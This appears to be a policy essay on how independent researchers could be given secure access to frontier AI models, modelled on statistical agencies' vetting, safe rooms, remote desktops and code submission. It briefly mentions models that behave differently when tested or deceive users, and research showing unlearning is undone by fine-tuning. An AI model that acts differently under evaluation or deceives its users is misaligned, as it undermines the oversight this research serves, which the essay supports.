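A researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established makes the final decision. It checks both the applicant and the project. The research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children, or assess what the platform is doing about them. The data and the period of access must be proportionate to that purpose, and the researcher must commit to publishing the results free of charge.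 If satisfied, the coordinator sends the platform a legally binding reasoned request.

The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and it may do so only because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It cannot object that the research is unflattering or unhelpful to its business. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data adequate for the same purpose, and the coordinator decides whether to accept it.

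The European Commission set out the details of the procedure in a delegated act, which is a set of rules made under the main law. It adopted the act in July 2025, and the act took effect that October. Platforms must publish an overview of the data they hold so that researchers know what to ask for. The coordinator sets the conditions of access and may require a secure processing environment. Researchers might request, for example, records of what users saw, how recommendation systems chose it and how the platform tested new features. Much of this is internal data that outsiders could not otherwise obtain.

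Early enforcement concerned a related right in the same article, which gives researchers access to data already public on a platform. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers. These cases suggest that the Commission will enforce access against large companies, but they are weak evidence about access to confidential data, where a platform has stronger grounds for objecting and a coordinator must judge whether the platform's security claims are true.

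Even if the Commission brought a chatbot under the Act as a search engine, the academics would need more than Article 40 offers, because they want the company to generate new recordings and train an altered model as well as hand over what it already holds. A law for AI research would have to create a right to run experiments. It could keep the rest of Article 40's procedure, including the short list of objections and the duty to offer an alternative.

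### The companies' case for a veto

An AI company can argue that the party responsible for a secret should make the final decision about who gets access to it. If a regulator orders access and the weights leak, the company bears the commercial loss and may be blamed for what thieves do with the model. It also knows more than the regulator about which layers reveal its architecture and which training examples might bring out a dangerous ability. Experiments also require staff and scarce computing time, and even statistical agencies may refuse a project they cannot support.

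The precedents support letting the company refuse access. The Census Bureau has full discretion over whom it admits, and British departments can decline to share data for an accredited project. Independent approval is fairly common, but custodians usually keep the power to refuse, even though the records they protect are much less attractive to a foreign intelligence agency than a frontier model's weights.

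These are good reasons for letting the company control how an experiment runs. It could insist on its own machines, remove a dangerous topic from the prompts or offer to run the training itself. They are weaker reasons for letting it reject a project without explaining why to anyone. OpenAI's undertaking to Apollo Research about unfavourable information is only a partial safeguard, because OpenAI still judges its own motives. Under a procedure like Article 40, the company would have to show a regulator what the security risk was and why no safer version of the experiment would work. The regulator would need engineers who could tell a real risk from an excuse, and until it had them it would probably defer to the company on the hardest cases.

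## Vetting researchers and punishing misuse

After approving a project, a custodian has to decide whether to trust the people who will carry it out. The US Census Bureau investigates applicants' backgrounds, whereas the British system mainly checks that they are competent. Both countries also train researchers and can imprison those who disclose confidential records.

### Special Sworn Status

The economist's clearance, called Special Sworn Status, subjects her to the same confidentiality law as the bureau's employees. According to the Department of Commerce's *Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* (2023), applicants complete the federal questionnaire for "public trust" positions (responsible jobs that don't involve state secrets) and authorise a credit check. She also lists her past addresses, jobs, studies and foreign travel, and supplies references. The Defense Counterintelligence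 and Security Agency (DCSA), which investigates people for much of the federal government, then interviews her and conducts the final review.

These checks may reveal that a researcher has a criminal record or heavy debts, or lied about her past, but not whether she can recognize a table that could reveal confidential information. The bureau considers her expertise when it reviews the project, and it teaches her the confidentiality rules in courses she must repeat every year. Everyone has to take the course on tax data, even researchers whose projects don't use any, because they might see some by accident in the laboratory.

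Foreign nationals can apply, although the Census Bureau warns that their applications take longer. All applicants, including American citizens, must have lived in the United States for 36 of the past 60 months and belong to an American institution. An American who has just returned from three years at Oxford is therefore ineligible.

Once admitted, researchers may not work on a project from overseas, and the bureau suspends the status of anyone who works abroad for three months or more. Researchers also update their travel history twice a year. Some of the paperwork may change, because the bureau invited comments on its security requirements until 8 September 2026, according to The Census Project's *FRN on Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data*.

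### Accreditation in Britain

Researchers must be accredited to use British government records under the Digital Economy Act. They usually qualify through a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics, or through at least three years' experience of quantitative research. The criteria may change, since ONS's *Digital Economy Act 2017* consultation on revising them closed on 23 October 2026. People who don't qualify can get provisional accreditation to work on a project led by someone who does.

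Both groups take a course called Safe Researcher Training and must pass a test. They then sign a declaration promising to protect the data. Trainers have organised such courses around the Five Safes since 2004, as Green and Ritchie note, so researchers learn the reason for each control as well as the rules. To renew full accreditation, researchers must pass the test again, according to ONS.

Accreditation also makes researchers publicly accountable. Their names go on a public register unless they give a reason to be left off. The UK Statistics Authority's *DEA Provisional Accredited Researcher Application Guidance v1.0* (2019) also required researchers to agree to publish the results of every accredited project before they could receive full accreditation.

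The researcher's employer must also make a commitment. The UK Data Service's *Apply to access ONS data* tells applicants to find an authorised signatory, such as the head of research contracts, to sign the access agreement for the organisation, since a professor cannot commit the university on her own. Some data owners add their own conditions. The Department for Education's *Apply to access the Longitudinal Education Outcomes (LEO) dataset*, for example, requires an individual declaration from researchers who already have full accreditation.

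These steps establish identity, competence and a formal promise. They don't include the American inquiry into debts and foreign travel.

### What happens after a breach

Under Title 13, a researcher who discloses confidential census information faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The section that creates the offence still lists a $5,000 fine, but the Census Bureau notes that the maximum has since risen. Britain's Digital Economy Act allows up to two years in prison, a fine, or both.

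The bureau punishes minor breaches less severely. Suppose the economist emails a table to a co-author before anyone has reviewed it. If reviewers would have cleared the table anyway, the bureau temporarily suspends her for a first offence and sends a warning letter, normally copied to her department chair or dean. For a second, it bans her from applying for new projects for a year and writes to the university president. For a third, it bans her for life. If the table instead reveals one company's sales, the bureau suspends her at once, and even a first offence can lead to a lifetime ban and a referral to prosecutors.

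The procedure encourages researchers to admit breaches. A researcher must report a suspected breach involving personal information within an hour, and if she reveals an accidental disclosure herself, the bureau may decide not to write to her dean. If she denies a breach that doesn't involve personal information, the official in charge still makes the decision, but must first consult the director of at least one research data centre that had no part in the incident, so that someone from outside the case sees the evidence.

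Institutions can lose access as well. Two or more breaches within 12 months may close a research data centre temporarily or permanently, which would punish everyone who works there. A custodian could go further and refuse all applications from a university or hospital. The threat is useful because it gives an employer a reason to do things that a distant agency can't, such as supervising a careless research group or dismissing one of its members.

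But a ban deters only institutions that want to apply again. A university with dozens of projects under way has good reason to investigate a breach, but a hospital finishing its only study has much less, especially if an investigation would embarrass a senior doctor. A custodian can refuse future applications from anywhere in the world, but if a researcher takes records to another country, the custodian may be unable to search her computer, prosecute her or make her employer cooperate. The FSRDC residence and affiliation rules reduce this problem by keeping the researcher and her employer within the jurisdiction of American courts.

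### Mistakes and deliberate attacks

Felix Ritchie and his colleagues hold that researchers with approved access cause most breaches through error or impatience. For example, a researcher might copy a figure into her notes, or send a co-author a table because the deadline is tomorrow. On this view, training works better than threats, particularly if it treats researchers as partners who are also harmed when a service loses public trust. People who understand the reason for a rule are more likely to follow it when nobody is watching, and people who don't fear the staff are more likely to admit a mistake. Green and Ritchie accept that training can't remove some human tendencies, such as the fondness for short cuts, and say that designers should build the computer system with that in mind.

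This view rests mainly on experience of running research services. The Census Bureau's rules are consistent with it, since they set a scale of penalties for disclosures that would have passed review. This shows that the bureau expects some researchers to be too impatient to wait for review, but not how common they are.

Others argue that custodians should design access as if someone will deliberately attack it. They can point to Australia, where the government released de-identified medical billing records for about a tenth of the population in 2016. Researchers at the University of Melbourne showed that they could identify some of the patients from facts already public about them. This is strong evidence that removing names is not enough, but we can infer little from it about accredited researchers, because anyone could download the file without being vetted.

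Records of past incidents can't settle the argument either, because they include the mistakes that honest researchers report but may miss thefts, which a competent thief tries to hide. A service whose known breaches are all accidents may have had no thieves, or may have failed to notice them.

The right emphasis also depends on how much harm each kind of breach does:

expected harm = (chance of a mistake × harm from a mistake) + (chance of a theft × harm from a theft)

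Suppose, with invented figures, that one researcher in 100 makes a serious mistake and one in 10,000 is a thief. If a theft does ten times as much harm as a mistake, mistakes account for about 91 per cent of the expected harm, and Ritchie's approach is clearly sensible. If a theft does 1,000 times as much harm, thefts account for about 91 per cent instead.

Statistical services are probably closer to the first case. An economist working at a thin client can misuse the data she sees, but she would struggle to copy the whole database. AI companies are closer to the second, because one successful theft permanently gives away the entire model. They should still train people as Ritchie recommends, since most visitors will be honest and some will make mistakes, but they shouldn't rely on training to prevent theft.

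### What a security clearance would add

A person who steals model weights may be working for a foreign government, and may have a spotless record for that very reason. Another may be an honest researcher who steals because someone has threatened their family. An oath does little to stop either. Technology companies already face insiders of the first kind. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of China.

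National-security clearance addresses these risks more directly than statistical vetting does.

| | Special Sworn Status | British accreditation | US top-secret clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Reviewed with the project | Degree or experience, course and test | Not tested |
| Personal history | Fingerprints, credit, addresses, travel, interview | Not investigated beyond qualifications and experience | Similar topics in more depth, plus foreign contacts and interviews with acquaintances |
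| Foreign nationals | Eligible if they meet the residence rule | Eligible | Excluded, with rare exceptions |
| Later checks | Yearly training, travel updates | New test at renewal | Continuous checks of official records |

Security clearances involve very different amounts of investigation. DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* lists a fiscal year 2025 price of $415 for both a moderate-risk public-trust investigation and the lower of the two investigations for access to classified information. The investigation for top-secret access cost $5,355, about 13 times as much. If a company asked for the cheaper clearance, it would probably learn little more about an applicant than the Census Bureau does.

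Even expensive background investigations miss people. Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance when he copied files from the National Security Agency. Coercion is particularly hard to detect because it can begin after the investigation has ended. The government now supplements periodic reinvestigations with automated checks of records, for which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) charged other agencies as little as $3.25 per person per month. These checks may pick up an arrest or a sudden debt, but they miss a threat to somebody's parents abroad because it doesn't appear in official records.

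The greater drawback of requiring clearance is that it excludes many researchers. Suppose the three academics are an American in Boston, an Indian citizen who joined her department two years ago, and a German working in Edinburgh. Under the Census Bureau's residence rule, the Indian researcher could apply after one more year, and the German could not apply from Edinburgh at all. A clearance requirement would normally exclude both of them unless they became American citizens. AI research depends heavily on people who work outside their country of birth, so requiring clearance would exclude many of the scientists best able to find a fault in a model. Foreign governments and their citizens would also have to rely on American researchers to judge systems they use.

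An AI company could not get security clearances for visiting researchers just by asking. The US government grants them to people who need classified information, and the weights of a commercial model are not generally classified. Congress could create a separate vetting scheme for people who handle dangerous models, with government investigators and a right of appeal. The scheme could admit citizens of other countries after checks by their own governments, which a company has no power to request.

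Such a scheme should cover people who could copy the weights, most of whom are the company's own engineers and system administrators. The three academics can run their experiments through software that never gives them the weights. If the company has built that software well, a hostile academic could misuse the results but could not copy the weights. Checks on identity, employment and funding, plus a training course, would then be proportionate. Requiring top-secret clearance would exclude two of the academics to compensate for a weakness in the company's computers.

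### Accounts, training and liability at an AI company

Named accounts would work for a model much as they do for records. The Census Bureau forbids researchers to share passwords or let in a colleague who has forgotten a badge, because its logs are useful only if they identify the right person. UK Biobank has had trouble with shared credentials, and prosecutors in the Google case said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. An AI company would also need a rule for AI agents, because researchers may delegate work to them, as METR's staff at OpenAI did with much of their analysis. An agent can't swear an oath or go to prison, so the researcher who starts one should be responsible for whatever it does under her account.

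The training would need new content. It would have to explain which details of a model are confidential, why nobody may paste recordings into an outside chatbot, and what to do if fine-tuning accidentally removes a safeguard. Academics might know never to publish a patient's age and postcode together but not realise that the number of activations at a layer can also be sensitive. A test at the end would be better evidence than a signature that they had understood the material.

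Institutional liability would carry over less fully to model weights. A university could sign the agreement on behalf of its academics, keep records of who worked on the project and promise to investigate breaches. But neither a university nor a small nonprofit could pay for the loss of a frontier model, so the threat of losing access would matter more than the threat of damages. A university banned by only one company could take its research to a competitor, but if all the companies honoured each other's bans, one company's grievance could end a researcher's career. An independent panel should therefore decide whether a breach occurred and how long any ban lasts. The Census Bureau takes a modest step in this direction by consulting an uninvolved director, but a company judging its own critics needs a stronger safeguard.

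Title 13 doesn't protect model weights, but American law already punishes deliberate theft of them more severely than the disclosure of census records. Stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. The law covers carelessness less well. A visitor who lends her password to a friend may have broken a contract without committing trade-secret theft, even if the friend then copies the model. A new law could make it an offence to recklessly expose the weights of models above a defined level of danger.

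A law on AI models would have to define the protected information narrowly. Title 13 protects the people and firms behind the data, and an economist who criticises the Census Bureau in a cleared paper commits no offence. If the AI law covered everything a company marked confidential, academics could face prosecution for reporting that a model deceives its users. The duty of secrecy should also end sooner than the economist's, which lasts for life because a person's census answers may stay sensitive for decades. A company has no comparable reason to keep researchers silent about a model once it has published the weights.

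## Safe rooms and remote desktops

Once the academics have passed their checks, the company has to decide where they will work and what they can do on their computers. Secure research services use three main settings. In a controlled room, researchers work at a thin client like the economist's. With a remote desktop, they open the same kind of session on their own computer. With code submission, they write programs using made-up data, and the service runs those programs on the real records out of their sight.

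### The same desktop in the laboratory and at home

The economist's thin client has no hard drive, and the laboratory holds no census or tax files. She logs in to the Census Bureau's virtual desktop over an encrypted line. From there she logs in to Linux servers, where she can use Stata, SAS, R, Python and a few other packages.

According to the Census Bureau, researchers who work from home log in to the same virtual desktop on the same servers in Bowie, Maryland, and they can't download files either. Only the equipment at their end differs. They connect from a personal computer, which is much more vulnerable than a thin client to malicious software that records the screen.

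The laboratory mainly adds control over the people near the screen. At home, nobody would see the economist copy a figure from the screen by hand. In the laboratory, badge readers control the door, sensors detect intruders, and an administrator works on site. Researchers may not let in cleaners or even security guards except in an emergency. They may not take handwritten notes or printouts of uncleared results out of the room, and they must lock up or shred their papers when they leave.

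The Census Bureau's guidance on phones is inconsistent. Its February 2026 handbook allows researchers to bring a phone into the laboratory and play downloaded music on it, but forbids calls, texts and browsing. Its web page on working conditions, last revised in September 2025, allows phones only for emergencies. Both rules allow phone cameras into the room, so the bureau relies on its security cameras to deter anyone from photographing a screen. The rule for home offices is stricter, banning phones and tablets, but the bureau is far less likely to catch someone who breaks it.

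### Who may work from home

The Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research*, last revised in April 2025, sets these conditions for working from home:

- Researchers new to the network must start their first project in a laboratory.
- Every dataset in the project must be eligible for remote access.
- Researchers must take a further training course, and the bureau tests their understanding of the rules.
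- They must choose one workspace in their home, and they lose access temporarily if they move house.
- An administrator inspects the workspace by video at least once a year.
- Researchers must sign an agreement accepting the penalties for breaking the rules.

Meeting the conditions does not guarantee approval, and the bureau may admit some members of a project and refuse others.

Six of the network's federal partners did not allow remote access: the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the National Center for Health Statistics, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Federal Reserve Board's unit for household and business surveys. The Bureau of Economic Analysis and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics allowed it. The Census Bureau allowed it for most of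 its own data, including data combined with tax records, and publishes a list of exceptions. So the economist could probably work from home eventually, but if she added a single file from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the whole project would have to go back to the laboratory.

### Small rooms that serve many custodians

Britain has tried to bring the rooms closer to researchers. A SafePod is a small prefabricated room with a controlled door, a security camera, protection for the monitor and a locker for the researcher's belongings. Administrative Data Research UK (ADR UK), which promotes research on government records, funded a network of them. ADR UK's *SafePod Network* reports 24, mostly at universities. In most cases the SafePod contains no data, because the researcher connects to the custodian's server, as in an American laboratory.

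The SafePod Network's main innovation was to let data centres share safe rooms. Darren Lightfoot, the network's manager, recalls in *SafePod Network completes installation programme across the UK* (2023) that the country previously had a limited number of safe rooms, each connected to a single data centre. According to ADR UK's *Our data services*, a researcher in a SafePod can access data from the ONS, the UK Data Service, the SAIL Databank in Wales and several Scottish and Northern Irish bodies. Each custodian still decides who can use its data, but it doesn't have to build and staff a room in every city.

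The network has since added secure desks and is now trying to develop a portable case. In January 2026 the London School of Economics opened the first of the desks, called SafePoints, for use in an approved room (ADR UK, 2026). SafePod Network's *Secure data access Services* describes a prototype of the case, called SafePack, for homes and offices. It has its own camera, monitor protection and location tracking, and the researcher plugs in a screen, keyboard, mouse and network cable. If it works as planned, a custodian could watch a home desk much as it watches a laboratory, but the researcher would have less privacy.

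### What the pandemic changed

NORC's enclave offered remote access in 2006, before the pandemic. But a service that depends on rooms is vulnerable when universities close, as they did in spring 2020, when research on Covid-19 was urgently needed. The pandemic also gave the British government a reason to permit a new kind of access to general practitioners' records, which researchers had never been able to use for the whole population, according to the Royal Anniversary Trust's *University of Oxford*. In 2020 the health secretary issued formal instructions, called Directions, that allowed OpenSAFELY to use the records for Covid research. New Directions in 2025 extended the platform to any healthcare topic.

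There seems to be no published comparison of how often researchers breach the rules at home and in a safe room, so there is no good evidence on whether remote access raised the risk. Such a comparison would also be hard to interpret, because home workers might have a better record even if homes were less safe. The Census Bureau lets people work from home only if they have already worked in its network, and its partners keep many of their datasets in the laboratory. The server's logs would be equally complete for both groups, but they wouldn't record someone photographing the screen or a relative reading over the researcher's shoulder, which are the breaches most likely to become more common at home.

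We can't learn much about the size of the risk from the American agencies' disagreement either. The Census Bureau says that whether a dataset is eligible for remote access usually depends on the terms under which the Bureau may use it, so an agency may keep its data in a safe room because of an old agreement rather than any bad experience with remote access.

### Submitting code to records nobody browses

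OpenSAFELY's designers, at the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute, did not think that deleting names was enough to protect a complete medical history, so they tried to let researchers work without looking at the records at all. The records stay with the companies that already store them for doctors.

1. The researcher describes the patients and variables she needs in ehrQL, a query language written for health records. OpenSAFELY's software generates random dummy data with the same structure.
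2. She writes her analysis in R, Python or Stata and tests it on the dummy data, using her own computer or an online workspace. Automated checks confirm that the code runs.
3. She submits the job. The platform packages the code in a container (a sealed bundle holding a program and the software it needs) and runs it on the real records.
4. She views the resulting tables and charts in a tool called Airlock and asks for the ones she wants to publish.

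Even this design includes a remote desktop. The Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025) explains that researchers open Airlock in a browser on a secure server to view results before anyone has cleared them for release. Airlock blocks very large files and certain file types, but a dishonest researcher might still write a program that prints one patient's details in a small table and read it there. She would leave evidence, however, because OpenSAFELY logs every run in public, unlike the Census Bureau, whose logs outsiders can't read. OpenSAFELY also publishes the code no later than 12 months after it runs on real data.

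The British Medical Association, the Royal College of General Practitioners and the privacy campaigners medConfidential had all objected to earlier plans for national research on these records, but OpenSAFELY's design won them over, and all three wrote to the health secretary in support of it. A more restrictive setting therefore made more data available, but it does not guarantee access. Optum, one of the two record companies, closed its data to researchers while it settled funding with NHS England, and the data were still closed in January 2026.

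OpenSAFELY makes errors in the data harder for researchers to find. They can catch a misspelt variable by running their code on random dummy data, but this won't show them that a hospital recorded weights in pounds for six months. An economist at a remote desktop would spot that by scrolling through the rows, whereas an OpenSAFELY user has to suspect it, write a test and run another job. The platform pairs newcomers with an experienced user to help them learn to work like this.

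### Rooms for inspecting AI training data

AI companies already use secure rooms to show confidential material to outsiders they don't trust. Authors who sued OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to inspect its training data to find out whether it included their books. In September 2024 a magistrate judge adopted a procedure that both sides had agreed to. The inspection would take place in a secure room, on a computer cut off from every network, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). The room is at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, and Futurism described the inspection as the first time OpenAI had let an outside party view its training data. Parties to other cases borrowed the procedure, according to *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (2025), a guide by the law firm Sterne Kessler. The guide adds that most such procedures copy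 the ones lawyers already use for inspecting source code.

The detailed terms for a similar case against Anthropic are public. In February 2025, lawyers for Anthropic and for the authors suing it filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Their agreement only partly resembles the economist's laboratory.

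| | FSRDC laboratory | Anthropic inspection room |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Thin client connected to distant servers | Secured computer with no outside connection |
| Hours | Most researchers may enter outside business hours | 9 to 5 on business days, normally with five business days' notice |
| Software | Standard statistical packages | Python with four data and text packages; more on request |
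| Devices | Phone allowed, with limits on its use | No phones, cameras or outside computers |
| Notes | Nothing that reveals uncleared results may leave | Notes may leave each day but may not copy the data |
| Monitoring | Cameras, and staff log all activity | Anthropic may watch from outside the room, only to prevent copying |

The rules on notes and monitoring differ because the two sides in a lawsuit are opponents. If Anthropic could read the inspectors' notes, it would learn their legal strategy, so the agreement bars Anthropic's lawyers from reviewing them. Inspectors who want extracts of the data save them in a folder, and Anthropic has five business days to hand them over or object. A judge can rule on an objection if the two sides can't settle it. AI safety researchers need similar protection when they study a company that might dislike their findings. An AI company that logged everything,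 as the Census Bureau does, could follow a critical study as it developed and prepare its response. Security staff should be able to check the researchers' logs for signs of copying without sharing the researchers' questions or early results with the people who built the model.

Courts have also gone beyond allowing access in a secure room. In January 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give the authors' lawyers a complete dataset used to train GPT-4 (Debevoise, *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up*, 2025). OpenAI objected that this would put the data on a less secure system, so the judge required the parties to file a new security plan under seal. Statistical agencies would rarely agree to hand over their most sensitive records this way, and it would be a bad precedent for weights.

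In another ruling, in July 2025, a magistrate judge stopped an expert hired by a group of artists from seeing confidential material and source code from Stability AI, which makes image generators, and other AI companies. According to *Artists' Expert Can't View Some Material In Stability AI Row* (Konnath, 2025), the judge decided that the expert's own work made him a "functional competitor". A company could raise the same objection to admitting many academics qualified to study a frontier model, since people who understand such models often build them.

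These cases show that AI companies can run a controlled room where outside inspectors read and search files. The packages installed on Anthropic's computer can count words and fit simple statistical models, but the agreement doesn't provide for running or retraining a frontier model.

### How much a screen can leak

A screen-only session would keep most of the academics' material inside the company. The weights of GLM-5.1, the open-weight model they could use for practice, take up roughly 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. Suppose that the closed model is the same size and that somebody pointing a camera at the screen could capture 100 kilobytes of usable data per second. Copying would then take this long:

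| Material | Size | Time to copy from the screen |
|---|---|---|
| One probe | 20 kilobytes | 0.2 seconds |
| Recording of one layer, last word of each prompt | 200 megabytes | 33 minutes |
| Model weights | 1.5 terabytes | About 172 days |
| Recording of 100 layers, every word | 10 terabytes | More than three years |

The capture rate is invented, and a thief ten times faster could copy the weights in about 17 days. The company should therefore limit how quickly the screen can change and investigate sessions that display long streams of numbers. The table also shows that remote access protects large files fairly well, because they are slow to copy by eye or camera, but protects small secrets, such as the width of a layer, very poorly. A phone ban and a watched room make a real difference for those secrets.

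These figures assume that the researcher can display the weights. In a statistical service, the server limits which files her account can open, and Stata doesn't need any others. Access is harder to restrict in research on a model's internals, because researchers usually record activations by attaching their own code to the program that runs the model, and that program has the weights in memory. Code that can read a layer's activations can often read its weights too, and fine-tuning requires changing them.

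The amount of hardware makes this worse. Custom code may need deep permissions on every accelerator, the specialised chips that run a frontier model. A faulty program could crash other people's work, and a malicious one could be used to try to break into the rest of the company's network from the research machines. The academics would need accelerators that nobody else was using, disconnected from the internet and the company's other systems.

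RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings meant to protect trained models from the most capable states. They would divide the system into isolated parts and use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. RAND argues that companies could build these data centers today with proven technology, but concedes that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. A building like this could protect a model while it answered prompts, but the fixed software in particular would hamper the academics, whose work includes writing new software.

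### Running the experiments as jobs

OpenSAFELY suggests a way round the problem because it separates extracting data from analysing it. Researchers extract patients' details with ehrQL, which OpenSAFELY controls, and then analyse them with ordinary statistical code. An AI company could write a recording tool and run it on the machines that hold the weights. The academics would choose the prompts and layers, and the tool would send the activations to a second set of machines with no weights on them, where the academics could run any code they liked in a remote desktop session. The company would have to secure one tool thoroughly instead of inspecting every program the academics might write.

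The academics could prepare their jobs on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model. This would help them more than dummy data helps a health researcher, because random patient records contain no real relationships, while GLM-5.1 does give true and false answers. They could therefore find out whether their method works at all before asking for time on the closed model. This arrangement would suit some of their experiments better than others.

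| Experiment | Suitable as a submitted job? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Record activations on 10,000 fixed prompts | Yes | The closed model may have different layers |
| Train probes and measure their accuracy | Yes | Ordinary programming errors |
| Fine-tune on approved examples, then test the old probes | Mostly | Training settings that suit GLM-5.1 may fail on the closed model |
| Find out why a probe fails on certain prompts | Partly | Each answer suggests the next question |
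| Search for unexpected patterns | Poorly | The researchers can't specify the question in advance |

The academics could therefore answer the project's central question without direct access to the machine that holds the weights. The company would fine-tune the model using the examples and settings they submitted, and keep the altered model on its own hardware. If the first attempt failed, the academics would change a setting and submit another job.

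How well this works depends on how long researchers wait between attempts. OpenSAFELY runs jobs automatically, without anyone reading the code first, and lets researchers see results in Airlock before the output checkers do. A company would be reckless to run strangers' code that way next to its weights. But if its engineers had to read every program, the academics might get one attempt a week. With a fixed recording tool, the engineers would only need to review requests that were unusually large or fell outside the approved settings, and routine ones could run within minutes. The company could also keep a public log of each project's jobs, including any it refused, although it might have to withhold any code that revealed the architecture and any training examples that weakened safeguards.

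Some work would still need a live session with the model's internals. A researcher trying to explain a failed probe might change one activation, see how the answer changes and use that to decide what to try next. The company could add common changes of this kind to its tool, but researchers will always develop new methods that the tool doesn't yet support. For those, a controlled room with dedicated accelerators is the best available setting, and the company should reserve it for researchers who have shown that they can't do the work by submitting a job.

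That room could be at a university and shared by several AI companies, each keeping its weights on its own servers and deciding whom to admit. The German academic could then book a room in Edinburgh to work on a model hosted in California. If every company instead builds its own room at headquarters, researchers will face the same scattered, single-purpose rooms that Lightfoot describes in Britain before SafePods.

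## Why model weights have no de-identified version

Agencies usually alter confidential records before researchers see them, so that the people described are harder to recognise. How much they alter the records depends on how strong the other controls are. If an AI company could similarly give researchers a harmless version of a model that was still worth studying, it could vet and supervise them far less.

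### How agencies make records safer

An agency begins by removing names, addresses and official numbers. It usually puts an arbitrary code in their place, so that researchers can still tell which records belong to the same person. Records in a secure room may need little more than this. For files that researchers can take away, agencies also use these methods:

- Coarsening replaces an exact value with a range, or a town with a region.
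- Top-coding hides extreme values, so that a salary of £3 million appears as "£200,000 or more".
- Sampling releases only some of the records, so that someone who finds a match can't be sure it is the person she is looking for.
- Noise adds a random amount to each value.
- Synthetic records describe invented people, whom the agency generates from a statistical model of the real ones.

Noise works because random errors mostly cancel out in large groups. If an agency adds a random error, typically five years, to every age, nobody can rely on any one age in the file, but the average for 10,000 people will be wrong by only about 0.05 years.

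Coarsening can remove just as little of the data's research value. Suppose a survey covers five workers from two towns in the same county, and the agency releases age bands and the county instead of exact ages and towns.

| Row | True age | True town | Released age | Released place | Days off sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | Aldby | 30–39 | Westshire | 2 |
| 2 | 37 | Corley | 30–39 | Westshire | 4 |
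| 3 | 52 | Corley | 50–59 | Westshire | 5 |
| 4 | 54 | Aldby | 50–59 | Westshire | 7 |
| 5 | 58 | Aldby | 50–59 | Westshire | 9 |

A neighbour who knows that a 58-year-old man from Aldby took part could find his row in the original file and learn that he had nine days off sick. In the released file, three rows fit him, so she would learn only that he had between five and nine days off.

A researcher loses much less, because she can usually do her work without the identities that make the records dangerous. If she assumes everyone is in the middle of their age band, she gets an average age of 46.5, close to the true 46.8. She can still see that workers in their fifties average seven days off sick, compared with three for those in their thirties. She can no longer compare the two towns or find out whether sick leave rises between 52 and 58, but most questions about age and sickness don't need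 that much detail.

### What a safer model would have to lose

Model weights are dangerous because the model's abilities could help someone make a weapon or break into computers, and because the weights as a whole are worth stealing for a competitor or a foreign government. The company can't remove either danger the way a data service can delete a column of names from a dataset, because the same weights contribute to everything the model does. A safer version would have to be much less useful to a thief but still useful for research.

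Dangerous material is easier to separate before training. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose secure research services, organised under the Five Safes, for biological data that AI developers might use in training. They sort the data into five levels. Most biological data would carry no restrictions, while the top level covers data that could teach a model how to make a pandemic virus more transmissible or more deadly. Under "safe data", the service would hold only what each project needs, using summaries instead of raw genetic sequences where possible. But if someone trains a model on highly hazardous data inside the service, Bloomfield and colleagues would not let the weights leave, and they don't suggest cleaning the weights so that they could.

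### Older, rounded and partial models

The simplest substitute is an older or smaller model, which can do less harm because it is less capable. A company might even publish such a model without losing much commercially. But it is a different model, and a researcher studying whether the newest one behaves differently during tests would learn little from an older one that did not distinguish tests from ordinary use.

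Quantisation stores each of a model's weights less precisely. Companies routinely use quantised models because they behave much like the originals, so a stolen one would still be useful to a thief. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that quantisation did not bring back knowledge that researchers had suppressed in a model with 6 billion parameters, and classes it as a minor perturbation. Quantisation could even make theft easier. At half a byte per weight instead of two, GLM-5.1 takes up 372 gigabytes, so the imaginary thief filming the screen would need 43 days instead of 172.

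Adding noise to the weights would be harder to get right than adding it to ages, because each layer works on the output of the one before, so errors carry through the model and don't simply average out. The model would still work with a little noise, but a lot would damage the abilities researchers want to study along with the ones the company fears. A thief could probably repair moderate damage by training the model further. There seems to be no published test of whether adding noise to weights makes a model safe to share, so it's unclear whether a useful level exists.

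A company could also release only some of the layers. Since text passes through the layers in order, the academics could record activations at layer 40 of a 100-layer model using only the first 40. But an incomplete model gives no answers, so they couldn't check whether the full model had produced the falsehood they asked for. They also couldn't fine-tune the whole model to see whether their probes still worked. A thief would still get 40 per cent of the layers, much of the architecture and a good starting point for training a replacement for the rest.

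### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a particular ability from a finished model. RMU, a widely used method, scrambles the model's activations on text about the unwanted subject and is designed to leave them unchanged on other text. Unlearned models often fail tests on the subject, but they may still contain the knowledge.

Brief fine-tuning regularly restores knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. In experiments in *Erase or Hide?* (2025), models with 3 billion parameters could not correctly answer any of the questions about the unlearned material. Researchers then fine-tuned them on as little as a tenth of that material and tested them on the rest. In the worst case, accuracy rose above 60 per cent. Since the fine-tuning hadn't included those answers, much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

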